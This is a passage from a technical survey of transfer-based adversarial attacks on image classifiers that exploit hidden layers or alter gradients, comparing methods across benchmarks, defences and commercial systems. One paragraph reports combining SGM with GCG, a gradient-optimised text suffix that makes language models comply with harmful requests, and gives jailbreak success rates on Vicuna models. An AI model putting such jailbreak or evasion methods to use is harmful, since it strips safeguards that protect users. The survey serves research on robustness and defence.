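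*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues that fits this view, in which the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter was less effective than PGD.

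These studies weaken the general argument that reaching more neurons should produce a stronger attack. They don't refute NAT, because they measured errors on known models rather than transfer, and because coverage rewards only activation, whereas NAT's generators can also suppress a neuron.

### Is one neuron a meaningful unit?

FIA, NAA and SAFER don't depend on individual neurons. If we rotated a layer's activations, replacing each with a mixture of them, and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation, the network would compute the same outputs, but no neuron would respond to the same thing as before. All three attacks would still produce the same images, because the gradients rotate along with the activations and $w\cdot h_j$ stays the same. These attacks choose a direction in the layer's space of activations, as ILA does with its guide. Versions of NAA that transformed large and small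 contributions differently would depend on individual neurons, but they transferred less well.

NAT does depend on individual neurons, so its results are better evidence that they matter. But its objective doesn't stop the other 511 neurons from changing, and a perturbation that fools 41 models presumably disturbs many neurons. Its generators could also be diverse just because they were trained on many different objectives. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of neurons seemed as meaningful as single ones, so generators trained on such mixtures might do just as well.

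An earlier attack suggests that choosing the right neurons is sometimes unnecessary. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that predict where people will look in an image. In one network, they used only 32 of a layer's 1,024 feature maps, picked uniformly and without regard to importance. Matching those 32 to the maps of a guide image was enough to move the predicted point of attention to its location in the guide. The attack failed when they shuffled the maps, so each map carried specific information, but apparently any modest sample carried enough. The attacked model was known to them, and the other 992 maps may well have changed too.

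How meaningful a neuron is may also depend on how the network was trained. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, altered images to maximise single neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The results often looked meaningless with ordinary training, but after adversarial training, maximising a given neuron produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. NAT's textures came from an ordinarily trained network, but from a middle layer, where simple patterns are more likely. FIA, NAA, SAFER and NAT all used ordinarily trained source models, so their results don't show whether neuron-level attacks would work better on a source whose neurons are easier to interpret.

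## Transfer experiments that alter the gradient inside the network

An attack can keep the output loss and still use hidden layers by changing how the gradient passes back through them. Such attacks need no target image or list of important neurons. In the papers that introduced them, the gains in transfer were large over plain gradient-sign attacks and usually smaller over stronger baselines.

### Shrinking the gradient through residual branches

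Many image networks, including every ResNet, consist of residual blocks. In each block, a residual branch computes a correction, $f_{i+1}(z_i)$, and a skip connection carries the input $z_i$ forward unchanged. The block outputs their sum, $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$. During backpropagation, the block multiplies the gradient by $I + F_{i+1}$, where $F_{i+1}$ is the Jacobian of the residual branch.

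Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that some of the gradient through the branches hurts transfer. An ordinary iterative attack on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. When they cut the gradient through the last two branches, the rate rose to 62.1%. Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) shrinks the gradient in every branch by a constant factor $\gamma$ instead of cutting it. For three blocks, the altered gradient is

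$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_3}\,(I+\gamma F_3)(I+\gamma F_2)(I+\gamma F_1).$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route back through the network:

| Residual branches on the route | Number of routes | Weight in the true gradient | Weight with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The route that uses only skip connections has one eighth of the total weight in the true gradient and about 30% in the altered one. In a network with 16 blocks, the route through every branch would have a weight of about 1/65,000. (The terms differ in size, so these weights are not shares of the gradient itself.)

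The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. With ResNet-152 as the source and $\gamma = 0.2$, SGM beat PGD by 26 to 35 points on six ordinary target models. It beat momentum by 4 to 14 points, and random resizing and padding by only 1 to 6. With DenseNet-201 as the source, adding SGM to an attack that already combined momentum and resizing gained another 6 to 10 points.

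The best $\gamma$ depended mostly on the source model, so an attacker can choose it by testing on a second model of their own.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended the method to networks without skip connections. Inception-v3 sends its input through parallel routes of different lengths, and the extended method shrinks the gradient once for every convolution on a route. This raised PGD's success on VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from favouring short routes, whether or not skip connections provide them.

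They also prove that some $\gamma$ below 1 makes the gradient point at least as directly away from the training data, which they associate with better transfer. The proof covers only a single residual block with two inputs and two outputs, under restrictive assumptions, so it gives little evidence about real networks.

### Treating rectifiers as linear

A rectifier (ReLU) lets no gradient back through an inactive neuron, because the matrices $\Phi$ in the network's Jacobian contain a zero for it. Linear backpropagation, which Guo, Li and Chen (2020) proposed in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, leaves out the $\Phi$s after some layer $m$:

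$$\tilde J = W^L W^{L-1}\cdots W^{m+1}\;\Phi^m W^m\cdots \Phi^1 W^1 .$$

Linear backpropagation came from Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave much like linear models trained on the same data. Guo and colleagues first tested this by removing the rectifiers from the last two blocks of a VGG-19. At a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, an iterative attack on the original network fooled a wide ResNet on 64.3% of images. Removing the rectifiers raised this to 76.7%, even though it lowered the source model's accuracy. The best result after retraining the modified network was 91.4%. Linear backpropagation reached 91.6% without retraining, because its forward pass still used the original, accurate network.

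In residual networks, removing the zeros from the ReLU derivative makes the gradient through each branch grow until it outweighs the gradient through the skip connection, which is the opposite of what SGM recommends. Guo and colleagues therefore rescale each branch's derivative to the size it had in the true gradient.

The ImageNet experiment altered the last eight blocks of ResNet-50 and attacked 5,000 images. The gradient-sign attacks ran for 300 steps, long enough for their success rates to level off. The table gives average success rates on five other networks.

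| Attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign steps | 22.2% | 38.6% |
| SGM | 32.0% | 52.1% |
| Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Linear backpropagation | 46.2% | 75.5% |
| Linear backpropagation, then ILA | 54.2% | 83.6% |
| All three methods | 57.6% | 84.7% |

Linear backpropagation beat ILA, the strongest hidden-layer objective in the comparison at these budgets, by 5 to 8 points. Using linear backpropagation's result as ILA's guide added another 8 points. The main comparison didn't include momentum, so the gains of 24 and 37 points over plain gradient-sign steps probably overstate the method's advantage.

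### Why a wrong gradient can help

The altered vector is no longer the gradient of the loss and may not be the gradient of any other function. Even a very small step along it may lower the loss. But the true gradient describes only how very small input changes affect one model's loss, whereas the attacker wants a larger change that fools another model.

Suppose two models each have a logit margin that depends on two input values:

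$$m_{\text{source}} = 1 - x_1 - 3\max(0,\ x_2 - 0.1), \qquad m_{\text{target}} = 1 - x_1 - 3\max(0,\ x_2 + 0.1).$$

The source and target models have both learned the same feature in $x_2$, but at the clean input $(0, 0)$ its neuron is inactive in the source and active in the target. Both models classify this input correctly, with margins of 1 and 0.7. The attacker may change each input value by up to 0.3.

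The source's true gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves $x_2$. It ends at $(0.3, 0)$, where the source's margin is 0.7 and the target's is 0.4, and both models still classify the input correctly. Linear backpropagation ignores the ReLU's zero derivative and gives $(-1, -3)$, so the attack raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.3. The source's margin falls to 0.1 and the target's to $-0.5$, so only the target misclassifies the input.

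The altered gradient can also be misleading. If the neuron became active only above 0.4 in both models, changing $x_2$ would have no effect. Under a Euclidean budget, it would also leave less room to change $x_1$.

In this example the altered gradient also works better on the source, and experiments show the same effect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, attacked four known CIFAR-10 networks. With five steps and a budget of 0.05, linear backpropagation raised the success rate from 67.0% to 90.2% on ResNet-50 and from 71.4% to 97.8% on VGG-16. After 500 steps both methods reached 100%, so on these undefended models linear backpropagation only made the search faster.

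They also prove that, on average, linear backpropagation gets at least as close to an ideal adversarial example as the true gradient does, after any number of sufficiently small steps. The proof assumes a two-layer network with random weights and a loss that measures how far the network's output is from its output on the ideal example, which a real attacker doesn't have. Under these assumptions, the altered gradient points directly toward the ideal example on average, while the true gradient has an extra term that turns it away from that direction.

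### Smoothing rectifiers and max-pooling

Linear backpropagation treats a neuron just below zero the same as one far below it. The Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), by Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, keeps some of the difference. It replaces the rectifier's derivative with that of a similar but smooth function, SiLU:

$$\sigma(z)\big(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

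This gives 0.93 at $z = 1$, 0.5 at $z = 0$ and 0.07 at $z = -1$. For strongly negative inputs it is close to zero, like the true derivative.

BPA also changes max-pooling, which divides a feature map into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each. The true gradient goes entirely to that largest value, but BPA shares it among all the values $v$ in the window, in proportion to $e^{tv}$. With $t = 10$, the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in a window would receive about 73%, 27%, 0.5% and 0.02% of the gradient, respectively.

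The main test used ResNet-50 as the source, 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The table gives average success over six ordinary networks and three adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | True gradient | SGM | Linear backpropagation | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| Momentum | 26.9% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| ILA | 30.5% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 47.3% |
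| Random frequency changes to the image | 33.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 46.5% |

BPA scored 13 to 20 points higher than the true gradient. It beat the next best method by 8 to 11 points on the first three attacks but by only 2 on the last.

In the ablation, much of this lead came from the change to max-pooling. With PGD, changing only the rectifiers gave 31.0%, barely more than linear backpropagation. Changing max-pooling as well added the other six points, although ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer. With momentum, the smoother rectifiers helped more, adding about four points over linear backpropagation, and the max-pooling change added another seven.

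### Vision transformers

BPA doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers, which lack the layers it modifies. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. If the rows of $Z$ are the tokens, one unit of an attention layer computes

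$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(ZW^Q (ZW^K)^\top/\sqrt{D}\big), \qquad Z' = A\,Z\,W^V .$$

The $W$s are learned weights and $D$ is a fixed size. The matrix $A$ determines how much each token draws on every other token. A change in $Z$ affects the output directly, through $ZW^V$, and indirectly, by changing $A$.

The Pay No Attention attack drops the second part of the gradient by treating $A$ as a constant. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. In a test on ViT-B/16 with 2,000 images and a budget of 16/255, dropping the attention gradient in all 12 blocks raised the success rate on unseen models from 29.9% to 42.5%. Keeping it in more blocks lowered the success rate. They also combined the method with random selection of patches at each step and a reward for larger perturbations. The combination beat the best rival by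 3 to 10 points on each of eight vision transformers, but those figures don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the attention gradient.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, argue that unusually large or small gradients reflect peculiarities of the source. At each block, their method (TGR) works as follows:

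1. Multiply the gradient by a constant scaling factor.
2. In each channel, find the $k$ tokens with the highest gradients and the $k$ with the lowest.
3. Set those gradients to zero, and pass the rest back to the previous block.

In the attention matrix, where each entry belongs to a pair of tokens, the method removes the row and column containing an extreme entry. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four source transformers, the reported average improvements over the best earlier attack were 8.8% on vision transformers and 6.2% on convolutional networks.

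VDC adds virtual connections between blocks, which give the gradient extra routes back without changing the forward pass. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested it when they extended SGM to transformers. With ViT-B as the source and TNT-S, another transformer, as the target, PGD succeeded on 26.0% of images, VDC on 31.9%, PGD with SGM on 32.6% and TGR on 39.5%. SIA, which transforms blocks of the image and uses the true gradient, reached 68.4%, and adding SGM raised this to 78.1%. Altering the gradient therefore seems more useful as an addition to a strong attack than as a replacement for one.

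One of the most striking results reported for ViT-B is probably a copying mistake. SGM appears to raise the success rate of MFAA, a hidden-layer attack, from 4.6% to 31.0% on one target, but all ten entries in that row of the table are identical to those for a different pair of methods.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also tried SGM on language models, which consist of similar blocks. They combined it with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of text that, when added to harmful requests, makes a model comply with them. They optimised one string for several requests on Vicuna-7B and tried it on new requests to other open models. Averaged over only two runs, SGM raised the success rate from 10.5% to 48.5% on Stable-Vicuna-13B but only from 2% to 6% on Vicuna-13B.

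*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) modifies the source transformer's forward pass instead of its backward pass.

### Less overfitting or recovered gradient?

Researchers disagree about why these attacks work. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose simple, low-level information that different networks share, and Wei and colleagues describe attention gradients as highly specific to the source model. On this view, the attacker should remove gradient that would overfit the perturbation to one model. Wang, Tong and He argue instead that rectifiers and max-pooling cut off useful gradient, which the attacker should restore.

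They tested their explanation by both removing and restoring gradient. Randomly setting more of ResNet-50's gradient to zero made attacks transfer less well. Randomly replacing zeros in the rectifiers' derivatives with ones made attacks transfer better, and replacing all of them worked best. For max-pooling, replacing about 30% of the zeros worked best.

The first test is weak evidence, because deleting gradient at random adds noise and should harm almost any attack. Losing gradient also can't be harmful in general, since SGM, Pay No Attention and TGR all improve transfer by removing or shrinking some of it. The second test's result is harder to explain by reduced overfitting alone, but it doesn't show that the restored gradient carries precise information. In max-pooling, even sharing the gradient equally among all the values in a window beat the true gradient.

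Comparing attacks with different numbers of steps is a better way to distinguish the explanations. If the attack overfits during the search, altering the gradient should help little on the first step and more as the attack continues. If the true gradient already lacks useful information at the clean image, altering it should also help a single-step attack.

SGM fits the first pattern. With ResNet-152 as the source, it gained 1 to 6 points over the true gradient in a one-step attack and 26 to 35 points in a ten-step attack, although Wu and colleagues used a milder $\gamma$ for the single step. Linear backpropagation looks more mixed. On three CIFAR-10 targets, it gained an average of 16 points in one step and 27 points in 100 steps. Its single step also fooled the source 92.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the true gradient, which suggests that the true gradient was a poor attack direction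 even at the first step. But faster search can't be the whole explanation, because the gain in transfer remained after 100 steps, when both versions fooled the source on practically every image.

A third possibility is that linear backpropagation may help by discarding the on-off states of the source's later neurons, on which the two models disagree. In the experiments behind ILPD, the attack that shrinks a hidden layer's displacement, replacing those states with the target's improved transfer. Measuring the angle between the source's gradient and the target's true gradient at every step, with and without each alteration, would test this. It would also show whether SGM and BPA correct the same error. Their corrections probably differ at least partly, because combining them with PGD raised average success to 44.5%, seven points above BPA alone.

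## Shared benchmarks and tests on commercial systems

Papers on hidden-layer transfer attacks report gains ranging from about one point to more than 40. These figures come from different experiments, so ranking the attacks by them would mostly reflect differences between the experiments. Shared benchmarks allow a better comparison because they run many attacks under the same conditions, though they also have problems.

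### Why published gains don't add up

The choice of baseline matters most. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) gained far more over plain gradient-sign steps than over steps with momentum, and some papers compare only against the plain steps.

The gains from different methods also overlap. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet tests at a budget of 0.03, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), ILA and linear backpropagation, each used alone, gained about 10, 19 and 24 points over gradient-sign steps. Those gains sum to 53 points, but all three methods together gained 35.

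How much an attack can improve on earlier methods depends on the source model. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) raised the success rate by 37 points over the momentum method with Inception-v3 as the source, but by only 12 with VGG-16, where the momentum method already succeeded 84% of the time. Perturbation limits in these papers range from 4/255 to 16/255, and step counts range from ten to several hundred. Some researchers also chose the hidden layer by checking results on target models, which an attacker facing an unseen model can't do.

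The problem isn't specific to hidden layers. Wang and colleagues point out that several attacks with modified gradient steps do worse than an older one called variance tuning. In their 2026 benchmark, variance tuning averaged 52.7%, while two of its successors, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. They blame unfair comparisons in the original papers and recommend four changes:

- Compare an attack mainly with others of its kind, and test separately whether it combines well with other kinds.
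- Use the newer public weights for ResNet models, which are more robust than the old ones because of stronger data augmentation in training.
- Save adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them.
- Report how much computation the attack needs.

Saving an image rounds every colour value to a whole number, which can change the perturbation by up to half a step, or 0.5/255. That is 1/32 of the permitted change when the limit is 16/255, but 1/8 when the limit is 4/255.

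### One source model, twelve unseen targets

Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Most of the untargeted attacks used ResNet-50 as the source model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Attacks with hidden-layer objectives or altered gradients normally also used momentum.

The other ordinary models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The five defences are an adversarially trained network, a classifier that takes a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the image, and three systems designed to clean the image before classifying it.

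The benchmark's average for each attack covers all 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself, where nearly every attack succeeds. The table leaves ResNet-50 out of the averages. (For several hidden-layer attacks, the printed average differs from the mean of the individual results by up to three points. The figures here use the individual results.)

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 (source) | 7 ordinary targets | 5 defences | All 12 targets |
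|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Baseline | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| ILA | Objective | 98.7% | 38.1% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| FIA | Objective | 98.0% | 39.4% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| NAA | Objective | 84.7% | 40.4% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Random Patch Attack | Objective | 95.1% | 65.3% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| ILPD | Hidden activations | 97.9% | 69.7% | 45.5% | 59.6% |
| P2FA | Objective | 100.0% | 79.6% | 48.8% | 66.8% |
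| BFA | Objective | 98.4% | 80.7% | 52.3% | 68.9% |
| SGM | Gradient | 100.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| Linear backpropagation | Gradient | 100.0% | 48.5% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| BPA | Gradient | 96.2% | 72.6% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Input image | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| L2T | Input image | 99.5% | 85.5% | 59.2% | 74.5% |
| OPS | Input image | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

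Hidden-layer attacks differ widely in how well they transfer. ILA beats the momentum attack by less than four points on the ordinary targets and does slightly worse on the defences, while the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) more than doubles the momentum attack's average.

BFA derives from FIA. It computes its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary iterative attack, aiming to suppress features specific to the source model and strengthen those that other models share. It also treats activations that support the correct class differently from those that oppose it. Wang and colleagues attribute BFA's lead to this separate treatment, but the benchmark contains no version of BFA without it. The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) disturbs the hidden activations several times according to their importance, then looks for pixels that produce the disturbed activations.

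Attacks that alter gradients do about as well. SGM and linear backpropagation, the two earliest of these, beat ILA, FIA and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) by five to eight points. The later Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) scores five points lower than BFA overall but almost the same against the defences.

SGM and linear backpropagation have equal averages, but each did better on different models. Linear backpropagation fooled VGG-16 on 87.7% of images, compared with 73.2% for SGM, while SGM did better on PiT, with 33.5% against 22.7%. Tests on convolutional networks alone would have shown linear backpropagation to be clearly stronger.

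The best attacks in the table transform the input image and use no hidden-layer objective. Even random resizing and padding, the oldest attack of this kind in the benchmark, beats ILA, FIA and NAA by about ten points. L2T, which learns a good combination of transformations at each step, beats BFA by about six points, and OPS, which combines transformations with random noise, beats it by more than 21 points. MEF, an output-loss attack that looks for adversarial images for which nearby images also have a high loss, averages 75.7% and also beats every hidden-layer objective in the table.

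Attackers may still gain from using hidden layers. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out combinations of different kinds of attack. Such combinations can help, as SGM and an image-transformation attack did in earlier tests. We don't yet know whether BFA's objective would improve OPS. There is little room for improvement on the ordinary targets, but OPS still fails on 39% of images against the adversarially trained network and 31% against the defence that uses noisy copies.

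The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. The benchmark fixes the number of steps, but many transformation attacks average the gradient over several copies of the image at each step. An attack with 20 copies needs 200 gradient computations in ten steps, while momentum needs ten. BPA changes the backward pass without adding copies, so it may compare better at equal computation. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the computation used, but their tables list only success rates.

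### The effect of counting the source model

Including the source model, ResNet-50, raises the averages of weak attacks most. Momentum's average rises from 33.1% to 38.3%, while that of OPS rises only from 90.4% to 91.2%. The published averages therefore understate the lead of good attacks over the baseline. BFA leads momentum by 33 points with the source included and by 36 without it.

Leaving ResNet-50 out of the average can also change the ranking. Over all 13 models, FIA has an average success rate of 41.0%, against 40.6% for NAA. Without ResNet-50, NAA leads by 36.9% to 36.2%, because it fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 84.7% of images.

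Except for NAA, the hidden-layer objectives in the table fool the source model on 95% to 100% of images, so BFA and P2FA transfer better while losing little success on the source. Some image transformations also weaken an attack on the source. DeCoWA, which warps the image, succeeded on 92.6% of images when the source was ResNet-50 and on 98.7% when it was VGG-16. An attack can therefore fit the source less closely even without a hidden-layer objective.

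The benchmark's separate test of transformer attacks has a similar problem, because the averages include success rates of up to 100% against ViT, the source model. When ViT is left out, the average for Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), for example, falls from 61.7% to 58.6%. The results also don't include a momentum attack computed on ViT, so they don't show how much of the attacks' success comes from altering the gradient and how much from using ViT as the source.

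Including source models in the average inflates the ensemble results most, because those attacks optimise against several source models at once. A momentum attack on four convolutional sources averages 66.8% over all 13 models but 52.2% on the nine unseen ones. Momentum reaches 27.7% and BFA 61.7% on the same nine when each uses only ResNet-50 as its source. On these models, a better objective helped more than three additional sources, though the four sources were all convolutional and most of BFA's lead over the ensemble comes from the transformers.

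Some ensemble attacks also query the target a few times. *TransferBench* (2025) finds that tests of these attacks are systematically too optimistic because they neglect how the choice of source models affects transfer, how the attacks perform on robust targets, and whether the queries are needed.

### Results that disagree with the original papers

FIA did surprisingly poorly in the benchmark. In its inventors' tests, with ResNet-152 as the source model, FIA beat the momentum attack by 22 points on undefended models. Its lead on such models was only five points in the benchmark, although Wang and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps and a related source model.

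Part of the difference comes from the targets, which differ from those in FIA's original tests. FIA averaged 59.1% on the three convolutional networks, against 49.6% for momentum. On the four transformers it averaged 24.7%, against 22.8% for momentum, so including them lowers its average lead. Even on the convolutional networks, its lead of 9.5 points is less than half the original one.

The Random Patch Attack differs from FIA in its masking. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, with ResNet-152 as the source, it beat FIA by only about one point, but in the 2026 benchmark, with a different ResNet, it beat FIA by 21 points. The change in masking is unlikely to explain such different margins. The chosen layer or some other setting may have put FIA at a disadvantage, although the results alone aren't enough to confirm this.

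A shared benchmark tests every attack on the same images with the same budget, but one team has to implement all the attacks and choose their settings. The low scores for FIA and NAA are weaker evidence than the high scores for BFA, P2FA and ILPD, because a poor setting can easily make a good attack fail, but a weak attack is unlikely to score high on twelve unseen models by accident.

LTP, the generator attack that NAT was designed to improve, has the best result of any hidden-layer attack in the benchmark. It averaged 75.1% over the 13 models, four points above BFA, although it doesn't weight individual activations. The comparison with BFA is only rough, because LTP's computation goes into training a generator beforehand and the reported results don't specify its source model.

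Two further attacks alter the source model's hidden activations while computing the gradient. One mixes the attacked image's later-layer activations with those of clean images, and the other adds random noise to intermediate layers. Both had an average success rate of about 45% on the twelve unseen models, 12 points above the momentum attack and level with random resizing and padding. At least in these simple forms, randomizing the network's activations helped about as much as randomizing the image.

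### Choosing the wrong class

Targeted attacks give a different ranking. Wang and colleagues allowed them 300 steps and counted an image as a success only if the model predicted the chosen class. The table's average again excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 (source) | 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | Output loss | 57.2% | 11.2% |
| Logit margin attack | Output loss | 56.5% | 11.0% |
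| Feature-space fine-tuning | Hidden-layer objective | 97.3% | 6.3% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | Hidden activations | 99.1% | 32.4% |
| ILPD | Hidden activations | 14.2% | 0.6% |
| BFA | Hidden-layer objective | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Everywhere Attack | Input image | 99.8% | 36.4% |
| L2T | Input image | 100.0% | 53.0% |

BFA and ILPD, two of the best untargeted hidden-layer attacks, hardly ever made a model predict the chosen class. They rarely did so even on ResNet-50, so poor transfer isn't the main cause. Their objectives push an image away from its original class but not towards any particular new one.

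Wang and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat attacks on logits when the target class is chosen in advance. Feature-space fine-tuning strengthens middle-layer features of the target class and weakens those of the original class, yet it transferred less well than either logit attack. They also group Po+Trip with the intermediate methods, although they describe its loss as using logits, and it averaged 4.3% on unseen models.

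Only Clean Feature Mixup clearly fits the conclusion. It randomly mixes the attacked image's activations with those of clean images, much like the untargeted mixing attack, and beats the logit attacks by 21 points. The mixing probably stops the attack from relying on details of ResNet-50. This is good evidence that disturbing hidden activations during the search helps, but little evidence on whether the attack's objective should use them.

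Image transformations again did better. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it made the unseen models predict the chosen class for 53.0% of images on average. That average includes four of the five defences against which L2T almost always failed. Its targeted success rate was 0.2% on the adversarially trained network and zero on the defence that uses noisy copies.

### BlackboxBench and ILA

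ILA does better on another shared test, BlackboxBench. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes this benchmark as covering 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark's online CIFAR-10 ranking (BlackboxBenchmark, *leaderboard cifar10*) compares ILA with the attack it starts from. ILA raised the average from 38.5% to 55.6% in one group of results and from 23.9% to 41.5% in another.

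In the second group, the starting attack has a 100% success rate against one of the nine models, so that model is presumably the source. ILA lowers success on it to 95.9% but raises the average across the other eight from 14.4% to 34.8%. This 20-point gain is about the same as ILA's original gain on CIFAR-10 when it started from gradient-sign steps, so the original result seems reproducible under similar conditions. The 2026 benchmark uses a different dataset from both of these tests, and it compares ILA with momentum.

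Methods that modify the source model did better in the same group. LGV, which trains the source further at a high learning rate and attacks several saved versions in turn, averaged 72.8% on the eight presumed targets. An attack using many sampled versions of the source's weights averaged 75.2%. The gaps between these methods and ILA are large, but they may be partly due to different starting attacks.

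One of the eight models was almost unaffected by every attack, which an average over all eight doesn't show. Its error rate was 4.2% under ILA, 4.7% under LGV and 5.0% under the attack with sampled weights.

### Adversarially trained targets

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including images that the network already got wrong without an attack. The results may therefore overstate how well transfer attacks do against adversarial training. Momentum has a success rate of 40.6% on the adversarially trained network, higher than on any of the transformers.

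The results suggest that images misclassified even without an attack account for most of the 40% error rate. The plain iterative attack scores 39.7%, one large gradient-sign step scores 40.0%, and FIA scores 41.1%. A weak generator attack still scores 38.4%. Attacks of such different strengths would be unlikely to get nearly identical results if they were causing most of the errors. The benchmark gives no error rate for unattacked images, so the exact contribution of the attacks is unknown. BFA scores 44.6%, but it may cause only a few more errors than there would be without an attack. On VGG-16, it beats the momentum attack by 36 points.

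Djilani and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only images whose predicted class changes. They tested 13 attacks, some purely transfer-based and others that query the target, against defended ImageNet models at a budget of 4/255. The success rate of LGV fell from 87.39% on a standard model to 2.17% on Salman and colleagues' 2020 adversarially trained model. In the 2026 benchmark, LGV scores 44.6% against a different adversarially trained network. That benchmark's budget is four times larger, which must explain part of the gap, and its inclusion of errors on clean images probably explains much of the rest.

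They also examined the experiments behind ten well-known explanations of why adversarial examples transfer. Five of the experiments included no defended target, and most used a large budget. The explanations may still be right for ordinary networks, but the experiments don't show that they hold for robust ones.

Among the attacks that Djilani and colleagues describe, SGM and Ghost Networks modify the source model's skip connections, but none of the pure transfer attacks has a hidden-layer objective. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about FIA, BFA or ILPD. The available evidence isn't encouraging, though, since ILPD beat plain gradient-sign steps by only two points in an earlier test against an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

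Changing the source model appears to help more. Using robust models as sources raised success by an average of 6.49 points across attacks and targets. The success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several source models and queries the target to adjust their weights, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. Djilani and colleagues warn that publishing stronger defences also gives attackers better source models. They also found that models built to resist white-box attacks such as AutoAttack resist transfer attacks better.

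A result from the 2026 benchmark fits this pattern. The Distribution Relevant Attack fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients better match the data distribution. It scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, 26 points more than BFA and ten more than OPS. It also scores highest of all the attacks on the defence that uses noisy copies, at 85.7%. Fine-tuning requires extra training, so the attacks don't use equal computation, but the result suggests that against robust targets, a suitable source model matters more than a better objective on an ordinary one.

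### Commercial systems

Benchmark models are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. The owner of a commercial system normally keeps the weights private, and may not disclose how the system resizes images, which filters it applies or when it changes. A successful attack shows that the system was vulnerable at the time, but it is much harder to show that the attack succeeded because it used hidden-layer information.

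The 2016 test on a remote commercial classifier was comparatively easy to interpret because the researchers only had to compare class labels. But the attack didn't use a hidden-layer objective, so its high success rate shows how well transfer can work without one.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tested their attack on a wider range of real systems, including Google's vision systems, search engines and multimodal models. They studied the common belief that adversarial images transfer better when the loss around them is flat, which is also the idea behind MEF. Their attack doesn't rely on hidden layers either.

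Attacks on multimodal models make the distinction less clear, because they usually steer the final embedding of an open image encoder. This embedding is the encoder's output, but in a complete multimodal model it is an intermediate result that the language model then processes. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between multimodal models largely to the shared embedding space they learn when trained to match images with text. Successful attacks on the final embedding are evidence that attacks on internal representations can work, but researchers have to run the same attack with and without the encoder's earlier layers to find out whether those layers help.

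The commercial system may also contain the same open encoder, or a fine-tuned copy of it. In that case the attacker knows part of the target, and success wouldn't show that independently trained networks share features. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the system might have resisted the perturbation, compressed the image, rejected it, or refused to describe it. Compression alone can undo much of an attack, as Zhu and colleagues found with detectors of AI-generated images.

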